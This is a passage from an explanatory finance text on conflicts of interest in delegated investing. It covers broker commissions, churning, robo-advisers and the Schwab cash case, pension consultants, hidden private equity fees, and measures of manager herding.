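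A fund company that charges 1 percent a year earns about 14 cents a year on $14.20, so it would need roughly seven years to earn back the extra dollar paid to brokers. Generous payments to brokers therefore make the most sense for companies with high fees or clients who rarely leave.

Funds that paid independent brokers more later performed worse. An extra percentage point paid to the broker was associated with a return about 0.50 percentage points lower over the next year, compared with funds of the same type and not counting the load itself. If the teacher's broker chose the fund that paid him $200 more, she could expect to earn just under $100 less in the first year. Weak funds may have to pay more because nobody would sell them otherwise, in which case the payment doesn't cause the poor returns, but the teacher still ends up in a weak fund.

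Christoffersen and colleagues also calculate that the average payment of 2.3 percent corresponds to 1.13 percentage points of lost return a year. This estimate is less certain because they measured what happened when funds paid brokers more or less than normal, then assumed that the same relation holds down to paying them nothing.

Fund managers can also pay brokers out of their own revenue, a practice called revenue sharing. In 2004, the brokerage firm Edward Jones paid $75 million over it. Its brokers could sell funds from more than 240 companies, but 95 percent of their fund sales came from seven "preferred" groups, which had paid the firm $82 million. Christoffersen and colleagues found that revenue sharing attracted money too, but had no statistically significant link to later returns once they accounted for loads. They suggest that revenue sharing does less harm because part of it continues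 as long as the client stays invested, and shrinks if her investment shrinks.

This is a weak incentive, though. One arrangement paid Edward Jones $7.50 a year on a $10,000 investment, so a 10 percent loss would have cost the firm 75 cents. In the funds that used both revenue sharing and loads, the study's estimate of the harm per dollar paid was also about the same for revenue sharing as for loads, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

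### How broker-sold funds perform

Clients might accept lower returns if brokers gave them something else of value. Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009), in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry*, looked for such benefits by comparing funds sold through brokers with funds sold directly to investors from 1996 to 2004. Broker-sold funds had lower risk-adjusted returns even before distribution costs, except among foreign stock funds, and brokers' clients were no better at moving between kinds of investment at the right time. Reuter (2015), in *Revisiting the Performance of Broker-Sold Mutual Funds*, reports the differences in percentage points a year:

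| Type of fund | Broker-sold minus direct-sold, all funds equal | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| Foreign stocks | −2.08 | +1.83 |
| Bonds | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Money market | −0.08 | +0.04 |

The US government later estimated that conflicted advice cost people with individual retirement accounts about 1 percent a year. The Investment Company Institute replied that broker-sold funds trailed by less in newer data, especially when larger funds counted for more. Reuter tested this claim on data from 2003 to 2012 and found it partly correct. Among actively managed US stock funds, the gap had fallen to about 0.30 percentage points with all funds weighted equally, but it was 0.65 to 0.70 points when funds were weighted by assets. If brokers had been guiding clients to the better funds in each category, weighting by assets should have narrowed the gap. In a broader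 sample that included bond and money market funds, the asset-weighted gap was only 0.18 to 0.40 points, depending on whether Reuter added back the yearly distribution fee.

Bergstresser and colleagues could not tell whether brokers provided benefits that returns don't capture or took advantage of their clients. Reassurance may be one such benefit, but a broker can offer it along with an index fund. In Reuter's data, active US stock funds sold by brokers trailed index funds sold by brokers by 0.64 percentage points a year, yet index funds held less than 3 percent of the money invested in US stock funds through brokers. Reassurance can't explain why that share was so small, because investors in both kinds of fund had a broker.

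Part of the shortfall may arise before the broker recommends anything. *Broker Incentives and Mutual Fund Market Segmentation* finds that only 3.3 percent of fund families serve both brokers' clients and do-it-yourself investors. Families that sell to do-it-yourself investors, who pay more attention to performance, spend more on portfolio management. Families that sell through brokers have less to gain from that spending, so even an honest broker may have weaker funds to choose from.

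### Identical bonds and undercover clients

The effect of a commission is easier to see when the products are otherwise the same. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied reverse convertible bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but may repay the buyer in a company's shares if the share price falls far enough. Banks sometimes sold two versions that differed only in how much they paid the investor. If two one-year versions paid 10 percent and 9 percent, someone who put $10,000 into the second would give up $100 and get nothing for it.

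Many people bought the inferior version of the bond. Brokers earned an average fee 1.12 percentage points higher for selling it, or $112 more on a $10,000 purchase. Because the fee depended on which bond the client bought, it would be an odd way to charge for the broker's time. In Egan's model, brokers help clients search among products but show them the ones that maximize expected commissions, given how much each client knows, so the least informed clients see the worst bonds.

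Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors, posing as ordinary clients, on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some brought a portfolio that chased recent returns, a mistake that generates business for advisers. Others brought company stock or a well-diversified portfolio of very cheap index funds. Advisers encouraged the return-chasing and pushed clients toward active funds with higher fees, even when the client already had the index portfolio. They recommended index funds in fewer than one visit in ten. The audits covered only early meetings in one city, so they don't show what advisers did for long-standing clients.

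### Disclosure, fiduciary duties and commission bans

Christoffersen and colleagues recommend showing clients what brokers earn from each fund so that clients can discount the advice. Disclosure can also change what brokers sell, though not always for the better. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) studied an Indian rule that made insurance agents disclose their commission on one kind of policy. Agents responded by recommending other high-commission policies that the rule did not cover.

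A fiduciary duty, which requires brokers to put the client first, has a better record. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, which combine investment funds with insurance. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling annuities with higher expenses and fewer investment choices, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to clients'. After the Department of Labor moved to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers advising on retirement accounts, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent, and insurers offered relatively more cheap ones. The industry changed its products before the rule took full effect, which suggests brokers had been selling the expensive ones by choice. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

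The department tried again in April 2024 with a rule that would have covered many one-time recommendations, such as moving savings out of a 401(k) plan. Two federal courts in Texas blocked it that July, before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeals in late 2025. That left in place a 1975 test that treats advice as fiduciary only if, among other things, the adviser gives it to the client regularly. A broker who recommends a single large transfer can therefore fall outside the test, even though the transfer may be the client's most important financial decision.

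Brokers in the United States must also follow Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020. It still allows commissions, but it requires brokers to act in a retail client's best interest when making recommendations, disclose their conflicts, and end sales contests that reward selling particular investments within a limited period.

The UK went further. Since the end of 2012, it has barred advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose investments they recommend to retail clients. Advisers have to agree on a charge with the client instead. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the change for the Financial Conduct Authority in 2014, found that sales fell for products that had paid high commissions. We would expect this if commissions had been influencing the advice.

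The ban also made the price of advice visible, and some people would not or could not pay it. The UK's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016) found that the share of advice firms asking for at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. The same reforms required advisers to have better qualifications, so the ban may not account for the whole change. Losing access to advice hurts someone with £20,000 who needs help, but not if the advice would have put her in an expensive fund. Commission bans may also lower costs by less than regulators hope, since some advisers make the same poor choices with their own money.

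### Churning

A commission on every purchase also rewards a broker for trading too often. Trading a client's account mainly to generate commissions is called churning in US law. To prove it as fraud, a client or regulator generally has to show that the broker controlled the account, that the trading was excessive given the client's aims, and that the broker intended to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded her interests. A broker can have control without written authority, for instance if an inexperienced client agrees to everything he suggests.

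Two ratios help to show whether trading was excessive. Take an account that averages $100,000, in which the broker buys $800,000 of securities over a year and the client pays $16,000 in commissions and other costs:

turnover = yearly purchases / average account value = $800,000 / $100,000 = 8

cost-to-equity ratio = yearly costs / average account value = $16,000 / $100,000 = 16 percent.

The broker has in effect replaced the whole portfolio eight times, and the investments must earn 16 percent for the client to break even. As rough guides, regulators and courts often treat a turnover above 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 percent as a sign of excessive trading. This account exceeds the first threshold but not the second, which is one reason neither works as a strict cutoff. The cost ratio is a better measure of harm. If the same trades cost $800, turnover would be unchanged, but the client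 would need a return of only 0.8 percent to break even.

Brokers used to have a strong defense if the client had approved each trade. Under the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, a finding of excessive trading required proof that the broker controlled the account, though not proof of intent. Regulation Best Interest removed the control requirement for retail clients. A broker now breaks the rule if the trades he recommends are excessive as a series, even if each looks reasonable and the client approved them all. In October 2022, FINRA applied the regulation to suspend a broker for six months and fine him $5,000 for excessive trading in a customer's account. Fraud claims for churning still require proof of control, excessive trading and intent.

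Charging a percentage of assets removes the reward for trading but gives the adviser a reason to do too little. At a 1 percent annual fee, a client with $100,000 who never trades or calls pays $1,000 a year for very little service.

### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks clients about their goals and tolerance for risk, then builds and rebalances a portfolio by formula. It earns no commission and has no sales target. Feng, Li and Liu (2025) explain in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* that many of these services charge a fee on assets partly to avoid the conflicts that come with commissions. But the company behind the service can still favor its own funds, take a share of other firms' revenue, or earn money by sending clients' trades to particular firms. It can also design the sign-up process to sell premium services.

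In 2022 the SEC issued an order against three Charles Schwab companies over their robo-adviser. The robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of each client's portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Suppose a client has $100,000 with such a service, including $10,000 in cash. If the bank pays her 0.1 percent on the cash and earns 2.1 percent on it, the bank makes $200 a year, the same as an advisory fee of 0.2 percent on the whole account. If the rest of her portfolio is expected to earn 5 percent, she also gives up an expected $490 a year by holding the cash. Not all of that is a loss, because cash is safer and some clients would want to hold it anyway.

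Schwab told clients that it set the cash level in their portfolios through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology." According to the SEC, from March 2015 to November 2018 Schwab did not tell clients that its own data showed the cash would leave them with less money for the same risk under most market conditions. The Schwab companies paid $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

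A dishonest broker has to steer each client separately, but Schwab made the decision about cash when it designed the portfolios, and the software applied it to everyone. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) treats default settings and fee structures as choices about whose interests an automated service serves. Such choices can harm many more people at once than a single broker could, but a regulator who finds a harmful one has much less to investigate than thousands of private conversations.

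Affiliated funds raise a similar conflict. Suppose a robo-adviser charges 0.25 percent and can fill a $100,000 portfolio with either an outside index fund that costs 0.05 percent or its own equivalent at 0.20 percent. Using its own fund costs the client $150 more a year and raises the company's annual revenue from her from $250 to $450. Not every affiliated fund is a bad choice, since some robo-advisers belong to companies with very cheap index funds. The client needs to compare the total cost, including fund fees, with the total elsewhere.

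Robo-advisers' questionnaires may matter less than clients think. Tertilt and Scholz (2018), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, tested how robo-advisers turned answers into portfolios and found that some questions had no effect on a client's risk category. Such questions can make a standard portfolio feel personal. Human advice isn't necessarily more personal. Feng and colleagues cite evidence from Canada that an adviser's own preferences explained more of what clients held than the clients' ages, time horizons or tolerance for risk. Those clients paid about 2.5 percent a year, roughly 1.5 points more than for comparable funds that adjust with age. If neither kind of advice is very personal, the cheaper kind has a clear advantage.

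Some clients benefit from automated advice. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studies clients of an Indian brokerage who began using an automated portfolio tool. Those who had held only a few stocks diversified and took less risk, while those who were already diversified gained little. The tool also reduced common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers. *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) examines Vanguard's service, which combines software with human advisers. The clients who gained most had little investing experience, held a lot of cash or traded heavily. Clients in both studies had chosen to use the service, so the results may not apply to people who would have to be persuaded.

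### Rules for automated advice

US robo-advisers generally register as investment advisers, so they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. In July 2023, the SEC proposed additional rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics, artificial intelligence and similar technology with investors. As Palkowski explains in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, firms would have had to eliminate or neutralize any conflict in which the technology put the firm's interests first, for example by optimizing for the firm's revenue or promoting its own products. They would also have needed written policies and records to show that they complied. The rules would presumably have applied to a language model that favored a sponsor's products.

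The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Schwab case shows that regulators can use existing law to punish a firm that misleads clients about a conflict. But a firm can often keep a conflict if it describes it clearly and gets the client's informed consent. Under the proposal, disclosure alone would not have been enough.

Trustees who delegate investment decisions still have duties of their own. Palkowski argues that the trust law most US states have adopted would probably let a trustee delegate investing to an AI system, because the law doesn't require the agent to be human. The trustee would still have to choose the system carefully, set limits on what it can do, and regularly check its work. A trustee who did this with Schwab's service would have needed to ask why it held so much cash and who earned the interest.

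## Pension trustees, consultants and hidden private equity fees

The schoolteacher's pension plan should be a much tougher client than she is, because it has trustees with a legal duty to its members, a professional staff, and enough money to bargain over fees. But it also puts more people between her and her investments, and each has a job or a business to protect. The trustees usually hire a consultant to recommend managers. They may also invest through a fund of funds, whose manager chooses among other managers' funds.

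| Who | What they choose | Who pays them | Whom they can blame for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees and staff | The mix of investments and the consultant | The plan or the employer | The consultant or the managers |
| Consultant | Which managers to recommend | The plan | The managers, or the trustees who made the final decision |
| Fund of funds | Which funds to hold | The plan, out of its returns | The managers of those funds |
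| Manager | The investments | The plan and, in private equity, the companies the fund owns | The market, or the style the client asked for |

The teacher chooses none of these people. She may not suffer directly from bad investment results, because a traditional pension plan promises her a pension set by a formula. If the investments fall short, her employer must make up the difference. For a state plan, that money comes from taxpayers, who watch the plan's managers even less closely than its members do.

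### Why sponsors buy a good story

*The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) examined how US companies chose managers for their pension plans. The corporate treasurer's office usually made the choice. Its staff had a reason to prefer active managers, because putting everything into an index fund would have left them with little to do. They also had a reason to hire outsiders, since they would have been responsible for any losses if they ran the money themselves. Outside managers gave the staff "an extra layer of people to blame", and they could also blame the consultant who picked the managers.

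A treasurer who has to explain a bad year to her boss needs a manager whose decisions still sound sensible afterward. Managers therefore sold clear strategies, frequent meetings and reassurance along with returns. Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that the need for defensible decisions may have drawn managers to companies with long records of growth, such as Merck and Wal-Mart. These are widely regarded as good companies, so a manager can easily justify owning them even if she overpaid.

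The study covered 769 pension stock portfolios run by 341 managers. From 1983 to 1989, their stocks returned an average of 17.7 percent a year before fees, compared with 19.0 percent for the S&P 500. Fees took roughly another 0.5 percent. Weighted by size, the portfolios trailed by 2.6 percentage points before fees, and they would have earned 0.78 points more over a year if the managers had stopped trading. When portfolios were weighted equally, trading made little difference.

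Seven years is a short record, and the managers held many of the same stocks, so the 1.3-point shortfall has a t-statistic of only −1.60. Earlier studies make the shortfall more believable, because they found that pension managers had also trailed by 1.1 to 1.5 points a year at various times since 1966. The evidence that the extra layers caused it is weaker. Lakonishok and colleagues relied mainly on the finding that mutual funds, whose investors choose mostly on past returns, had done about 0.5 to 1 point better before fees. They treated this comparison cautiously, partly because mutual funds owned more small companies.

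### Hiring winners and firing losers

Lakonishok and colleagues found some support for hiring managers on past performance. Managers in the top quarter over three years beat those in the bottom quarter by 2.1 percentage points a year over the next three, but a plan that hired top-quarter managers still could not expect to beat an index fund after fees.

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied about 3,400 plan sponsors from 1994 to 2003. The sponsors hired managers who had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin but did not do so after being hired. In a 2006 draft of the paper, according to LeCompte, newly hired US stock managers had excess returns of 12.0 percent before hiring and 0.7 percent after.

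Sponsors fired managers for poor performance and for other reasons. Afterward, the fired managers roughly matched their benchmarks, and some beat them. Goyal and Wahal found that sponsors would have earned about the same if they had kept the fired managers instead of replacing them.

Sponsors could get these results without being disloyal. A manager hired after a lucky streak will usually disappoint, and so will a skilled one who attracts too much money, as in Berk and Green's model. The cost of switching is harder to justify. If it costs 1 percent to sell the old manager's $50 million portfolio and buy the new one's, the plan starts $500,000 behind. A treasurer may still prefer to switch because she can tell her boss she has dealt with the problem.

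In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024) found that plans were more likely to hire firms with personal connections to them, and that these connections mattered about as much as past performance. The connected firms did not go on to earn higher returns, as they should have if the connections had given trustees useful information about skill. In a 2020 draft covering $1.6 trillion of hiring decisions from 2002 to 2017, Goyal and colleagues also found that the firms plans chose did significantly worse than those they could have chosen instead.

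### What consultants add

Consultants could correct these mistakes, since their job is to compare managers. Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2014), in *Picking winners*, tested this with survey data from firms that had 90 percent of the consulting market. Consultants' recommendations strongly influenced where plans invested, and depended more on softer judgments about managers than on past returns.

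The published study found no evidence that following consultants' recommendations for US stock funds made plans any richer, according to CFA Institute's digest, *Picking Winners* (2017). An earlier draft, summarized in LeCompte's *Investment Consultant Expertise*, found that recommended funds trailed other funds by about 1 percent a year from 1999 to 2011, with all funds weighted equally.

Consultants had been telling clients that their recommendations were successful. *Investment Consultants' Claims about Their Own Performance* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) traced these claims to how the consultants calculated performance. Some compared recommended managers with a benchmark instead of with other managers, so a year in which most managers beat the benchmark made the consultant look skilled. Others included simulated returns, or returns from before the recommendation. Some counted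 only products that had kept their rating, so a consultant could improve its apparent record by dropping a manager after a bad year and leaving that year out.

Cookson and colleagues found that the products consultants recommended earned about the same returns as others but stayed closer to their benchmarks. We would expect a consultant who wants to avoid blame to recommend such products, because a client is unlikely to fire her over a manager who never falls far behind. Trustees may also prefer such managers, whether for their own sake or the plan's.

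In the UK, consultants advised on £1.6 trillion of pension assets in 2018, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Some also offered fiduciary management, in which trustees let a firm make investment decisions for them. Fiduciary managers ran over £110 billion by 2018. A consultant who sells this service has a reason to recommend it, and trustees who rely only on that consultant get no independent advice on whether they need it.

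That year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found competition problems in both businesses. According to Censeo's *CMA Investigation into Investment Consultancy* (2019), consulting had many firms and no great barriers to entry, but some plans, especially smaller ones, never considered switching. Trustees seldom set objectives for their consultants and had too little information to judge whether the consultants were worth the money, which limited how much competition could help them.

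The CMA required trustees to set objectives for their consultants and to hold a competitive tender before handing more than 20 percent of a plan's assets to a fiduciary manager. MoneyAge's *CMA’s final report finds schemes must run competitive tender* reports that trustees who had already handed over that much without a tender had to hold one within five years of the original appointment. Firms also had to keep their advice separate from their marketing of fiduciary management.

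### Who sits on the board

Trustees might choose badly because they know too little about investing or because they want something other than high returns. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh separated these explanations in *Political Representation and Governance* (2018) by comparing private equity investments across US public pension plans that had different kinds of boards. An earlier draft covered 210 plans and more than 13,000 investments from 1990 to 2011, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why Politics Has No Place on Pension Boards*.

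Plans with more state officials on their boards earned lower returns, even though these officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. Boards dominated by members elected by fellow employees also underperformed, but by less, and the members' lack of financial experience explained the shortfall. The draft found that boards with many state officials put too much money into small funds, funds in their own state, and inexperienced managers with few other investors. Plans did worse when their officials had received more money in political contributions from the finance industry, but these contributions did not explain all of the underperformance.

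State law often fixed the makeup of these boards decades ago, so the officials probably did not get their seats because of bad returns. States with such laws may differ in other ways that affect investing. Still, if ignorance were the main problem, the better-informed officials should not have done worse than the elected employees.

### Evidence that institutional managers earn their fees

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Asset managers* (Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, 2019), which used data on $18 trillion of assets. From 2000 to 2012, institutions' active accounts beat their strategy benchmarks by 0.88 percent a year before fees and 0.44 percent after. On a $50 million account, the plan would have gained $220,000 a year over the benchmark, and the manager would have collected about the same amount in fees.

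The gains came from the kinds of securities managers held. A manager might, for example, have favored small or cheap companies in years when those did well. A plan doesn't need an active manager for that if it can buy the same mix of securities through low-cost funds. Gerakos and colleagues therefore worked out the best portfolios institutions could have built from the index and institutional mutual funds available at the time, and found that these would not have earned more for their risk than the managers did. The average institution seems to have got reasonable value from its managers in those years, though newer and cheaper index funds may have changed that.

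The S&P scorecard described earlier, in which 80 percent of institutions' equity accounts trailed after fees, covers a later decade than the study by Gerakos and colleagues. It also reports the share of accounts that trailed, while Gerakos and colleagues measured average returns. Their results make it harder to argue that layers of delegation always lead to bad managers, but they don't justify firing one adequate manager to hire another, or paying a consultant whose recommendations do no better than the rest.

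### How fees stack

Each layer takes its fee from what the layer below has left. On the traditional terms of 2 percent plus 20 percent, a hedge fund that earns 10 percent before fees leaves the plan with 6.4 percent. If the plan invests through a fund of funds that charges a further 1 percent plus 10 percent of what remains, it keeps

0.9 × (6.4 − 1) = 4.86 percent,

which is less than half of what the investments earned. The plan keeps an even smaller share when returns are low, because the fixed fees don't fall with them.

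| Return before fees | After the hedge fund's fees | After the fund of funds' fees | Share the plan keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.26% | 25% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 4.86% | 49% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 12.06% | 60% |

The fund of funds may be worth its fee if it finds better managers. In this example, those managers would have to earn about 12.1 percent before fees, instead of 10, for the plan to net the 6.4 percent it could have earned without the fund of funds.

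Spreading money across managers can make performance fees more expensive. Suppose a fund of funds puts half its money with a manager who gains 20 percent and half with one who loses 10 percent, for an average return of 5 percent before fees. Both managers charge 2 percent, and the first also takes a performance fee, so their returns fall to 14.4 percent and minus 12 percent. The average is now 1.2 percent, and after the fund of funds takes its share, the pension plan earns 0.18 percent. If both managers had gained 5 percent, the plan would have earned 1.26 percent. It earns less when their results differ because it pays a performance fee on the first manager's gains and gets no refund for the second manager's losses.

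### What private equity managers charge

Investors in a private equity fund can see two of its charges in their contract. The first is a management fee, usually about 0.5 percent of the money they have promised, charged every quarter. The second is carried interest, a share of the profits that the manager typically receives only if investors earn at least 8 percent a year after fees.

Managers can also charge the companies their funds buy. A company pays a transaction fee when the fund buys it, and usually pays monitoring fees every quarter afterward. The pension plan never gets a bill for these portfolio-company fees, but it owns part of the company, so each payment reduces the value of its stake.

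Many contracts require the manager to give some of this money back by reducing the management fee, which is called an offset. Suppose a fund owns all of a company and the manager charges the company $10 million. With an 80 percent offset, the management fee falls by $8 million, and the manager gains $2 million at investors' expense. Without an offset, the manager keeps the whole $10 million. If the company had instead paid the $10 million to the fund as profit, the manager would have been entitled to only about 20 percent of it.

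*Private Equity Portfolio Company Fees* (Phalippou, Rauch and Umber) examines 592 US buyouts worth a total of $1.1 trillion and finds that these fees came to nearly $20 billion, or 6 percent of the equity that managers had invested. Roughly half were transaction fees. The researchers had to collect the numbers from 25,000 pages of SEC filings. Investors agree to the offset when they join a fund, but the manager sets the fees later in contracts with the companies, and investors normally don't see those contracts.

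The largest buyout in the study was the $45 billion purchase of Energy Future Holdings in 2007. KKR, TPG and Goldman Sachs controlled nine of the company's 14 board seats. The company agreed to pay a $300 million transaction fee, nearly all of it to these three firms, and an annual fee of $35 million, rising 2 percent a year. Over ten years, the annual fee alone would total about $383 million.

Phalippou and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the fees. If the fees paid for work, companies that were riskier or harder to monitor should have paid more, but they didn't. The contracts did not require managers to do any particular work to earn the monitoring fee. The researchers also tested whether the fees saved tax, since a company can deduct a fee from its taxable profit but not a dividend. Only about half of the companies had any profit before tax, and the profitable ones paid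 no more than the others. What a company paid depended mostly on which manager owned it.

Investors eventually disciplined managers who charged high fees, but it took about two decades. After the fees became widely known, managers who had charged less raised more money, even after the researchers accounted for past performance. Half of those who had charged the most had not raised another fund since the financial crisis. CalPERS, one of the largest US pension plans, had not been tracking these fees. A 2015 draft of the study estimated that the plan had paid $2.6 billion in such fees through funds started between 1991 and 2008, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Private Equity LPs Pay $2B a Year for 'Miscellaneous'*.

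### What the SEC's examiners found

Most private equity managers did not have to register with the SEC until 2012. Over the next two years, its staff examined more than 150 of them. Andrew Bowden, who ran the examinations, reported the results in a speech, *Spreading Sunshine in Private Equity* (Bowden, 2014). When examiners looked at how firms handled fees and expenses, they found what they believed were legal violations or serious weaknesses in controls more than half the time. (A weakness in controls doesn't mean that a firm took money it wasn't owed.)

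Many of the problems involved managers shifting their own costs onto investors. Some firms advertised experienced executives, called operating partners, as members of their team, then had the fund or its companies pay them. Because these people were technically not employees, their pay usually did not reduce the management fee. In the worst cases, a firm presented someone to investors as an employee while raising money, then dismissed them and had the fund or one of its companies hire them as a consultant.

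Bowden also described accelerated monitoring fees. A manager might have a company sign a ten-year monitoring contract, although funds typically sell their companies after about five years. The sale then triggers payment for the remaining years, even though the manager will do no more monitoring. At $5 million a year, a company sold after five years would owe $25 million, less a small discount for early payment.

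Bowden said that pension plans investigated managers carefully before investing but watched them much less closely afterward. By then they had locked up their money, and most contracts didn't give them enough information to check what managers were doing. An investor who found a problem would have had to organize the others, and might not have been able to identify them.

In June 2015, KKR agreed to pay nearly $30 million over broken-deal expenses, the cost of lawyers, research and other work on purchases that fall through. According to the SEC, KKR incurred $338 million of these expenses over six years and wrongly charged more than $17 million of them to its main funds. Fortune's *SEC slams KKR for breaching fiduciary duty* (2015) reported that other investors in the same deals, including KKR executives, had paid none of the broken-deal expenses. Pension plans were left to pay for the failed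 purchases, even though these other investors shared in the completed ones.

Blackstone settled over accelerated monitoring fees that October. According to the SEC's order, the payments lowered the value of companies just before their sale or stock market listing, at the expense of the funds that owned them. The SEC also found that Blackstone had negotiated a better deal on legal fees for itself than for its funds without properly telling investors. The firm paid about $39 million, including $28.8 million to investors, without admitting or denying the findings, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC slams Blackstone over monitoring fees*. In both cases, the SEC objected to the firm's failure to disclose, and a manager can still charge such fees if investors agree to them.

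### Unequal terms and the fight over disclosure

Investors in the same private equity fund may pay different fees. A large pension plan can negotiate a side letter, a separate agreement that gives it a lower management fee or a more generous offset. On a $100 million commitment, a fee of 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent saves $500,000 a year. Some of the discount may reflect the lower cost of dealing with one large client. But side letters also let the investors with the most bargaining power protect themselves without protecting anyone else. Mutual fund companies similarly charge institutions less than savers for the same portfolio.

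According to Holland & Knight's *Private Fund Advisers, Breathe Easier* (2024), the SEC tried to address hidden fees and unequal terms in August 2023 by adopting five rules for private fund managers. The rules covered quarterly statements, audits, preferential treatment, restricted activities, and deals in which a manager arranges for investors to sell or exchange their stakes. The quarterly statements would have listed fees and expenses, including those that portfolio companies paid to the manager.

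Six industry groups sued, and in June 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out all five rules. The three judges agreed that neither legal provision the SEC had relied on gave it the power to issue them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Vacates Private Fund Adviser Rule*. Congress had deliberately exempted private funds from the detailed rules that apply to mutual funds. The judges also reasoned that the manager's client is the fund, so the manager has a duty to disclose to the fund and not to its investors, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates the SEC’s Private Fund Adviser Rules* explains. This is awkward for pension plans because the manager usually controls the fund as well.

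The SEC did not take the case to the Supreme Court. Foley & Lardner's *Fifth Circuit Rules SEC Exceeded Its Authority* points out that managers still owe a fiduciary duty and must disclose conflicts of interest, so the SEC can still bring cases like those against KKR and Blackstone. In 2025, the Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in private funds, issued a new template for reporting fees and expenses, but managers don't have to use it. Trustees who want to know what portfolio companies pay their manager therefore have to negotiate a contractual right to that information while they can still refuse to invest.

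## Herding, and whether the fault lies in self-interest or in evaluation

Pension plan members bear a cost both when staff hire a consultant to have somebody to blame and when a private equity firm charges its investors, but not its own executives, for failed purchases. The firm is simply taking money, whereas the staff may sincerely want the plan to do well.

If self-interest is at fault, managers know what would serve their clients but choose what pays them better. If the fault lies in evaluation instead, managers mean well enough but adapt to employers and clients who judge them on noisy returns, over short periods and against one another.

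How managers invest their own money can show whether they believe in the funds they run. A manager who holds what her clients hold probably does. One who sells a fund she knows is bad should keep her savings out of it, but so should one who runs her fund timidly to protect her job, since nobody will fire her over her own savings. To tell greed from fear of dismissal, researchers therefore have to see what changes a manager's conduct.

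| | Self-interest | Evaluation | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own savings | Unlike clients' | Unlike clients' | Like clients' |
| What changes her conduct | What a sale, trade or report pays her | How soon, and against whom, others judge her | What she believes about investing |
| Who does it most | Managers with poorly informed clients | Managers with insecure jobs | Anyone who shares the belief |

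### How often managers trade together

Herding is the tendency of managers to buy or sell the same stocks at the same time. It is a good test case because a manager earns no commission by copying her rivals, so greed is not the obvious motive.

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, devised the standard measure. For each stock in each quarter,

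herding = |share of managers buying − expected share| − gap expected by chance.

The first share counts only managers who changed their holdings of that stock. The expected share is the proportion of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter, so widespread buying in a quarter when most managers had new money to invest does not count as herding. The last term adjusts for chance, since even managers who decide independently rarely split exactly as expected.

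If seven of ten managers buy a stock when the expected share is half, the gap is 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 12.3 points among ten managers, so measured herding is the remaining 7.7 points. If 70 of 100 managers buy, the average gap from chance is only 4.0 points, and measured herding is 16.0 points.

Among 341 managers of US pension money from 1985 to 1989, the herding measure averaged 2.7 percent, with a median of only 0.1 percent. It averaged 6.1 percent in the stocks of the smallest fifth of companies and 1.6 percent in those of the largest fifth, where the managers did most of their trading. Other managers' trades explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether a given manager bought or sold. Lakonishok and colleagues were surprised to find so little herding, because these managers competed for the same clients and the same service evaluated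 them all.

Wermers (1999), in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, applied the herding measure to nearly all US mutual funds from 1975 to 1994. It averaged 3.4 percent for stocks that at least five funds traded in a quarter. Aggressive growth funds herded more (4.0 percent) than funds that also sought income (1.6 percent).

These averages probably understate how often managers trade in the same direction. Suppose every stock has a popular side, either buying or selling, and each manager has a 60 percent chance of choosing it. If ten managers trade each stock, the measure averages only 2.4 percent. The measure subtracts the full gap from an even split that chance alone would produce, which is too much because chance sometimes pushes the split back toward even. A figure near 3 percent is therefore compatible with a fair amount of herding, though not with extreme herding. The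 pension data also can't show whether managers moved into or out of the stock market together, because every portfolio held only stocks.

Managers can trade together without copying each other. Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers (1995), in *Momentum Investment Strategies, Portfolio Performance, and Herding*, found that 77 percent of mutual funds tended to buy stocks that had recently risen, which would lead many of them to the same stocks independently. Managers also talk to each other. Hong, Kubik and Stein found that managers were more likely to buy a stock when managers at other firms in their city were buying it, according to Investment Executive's *Money managers influence one another*.

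### Why a manager might ignore what she knows

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed why a manager who cares about her reputation might copy others even when she has useful information of her own. The numbers below are for a simple version of its model from *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011).

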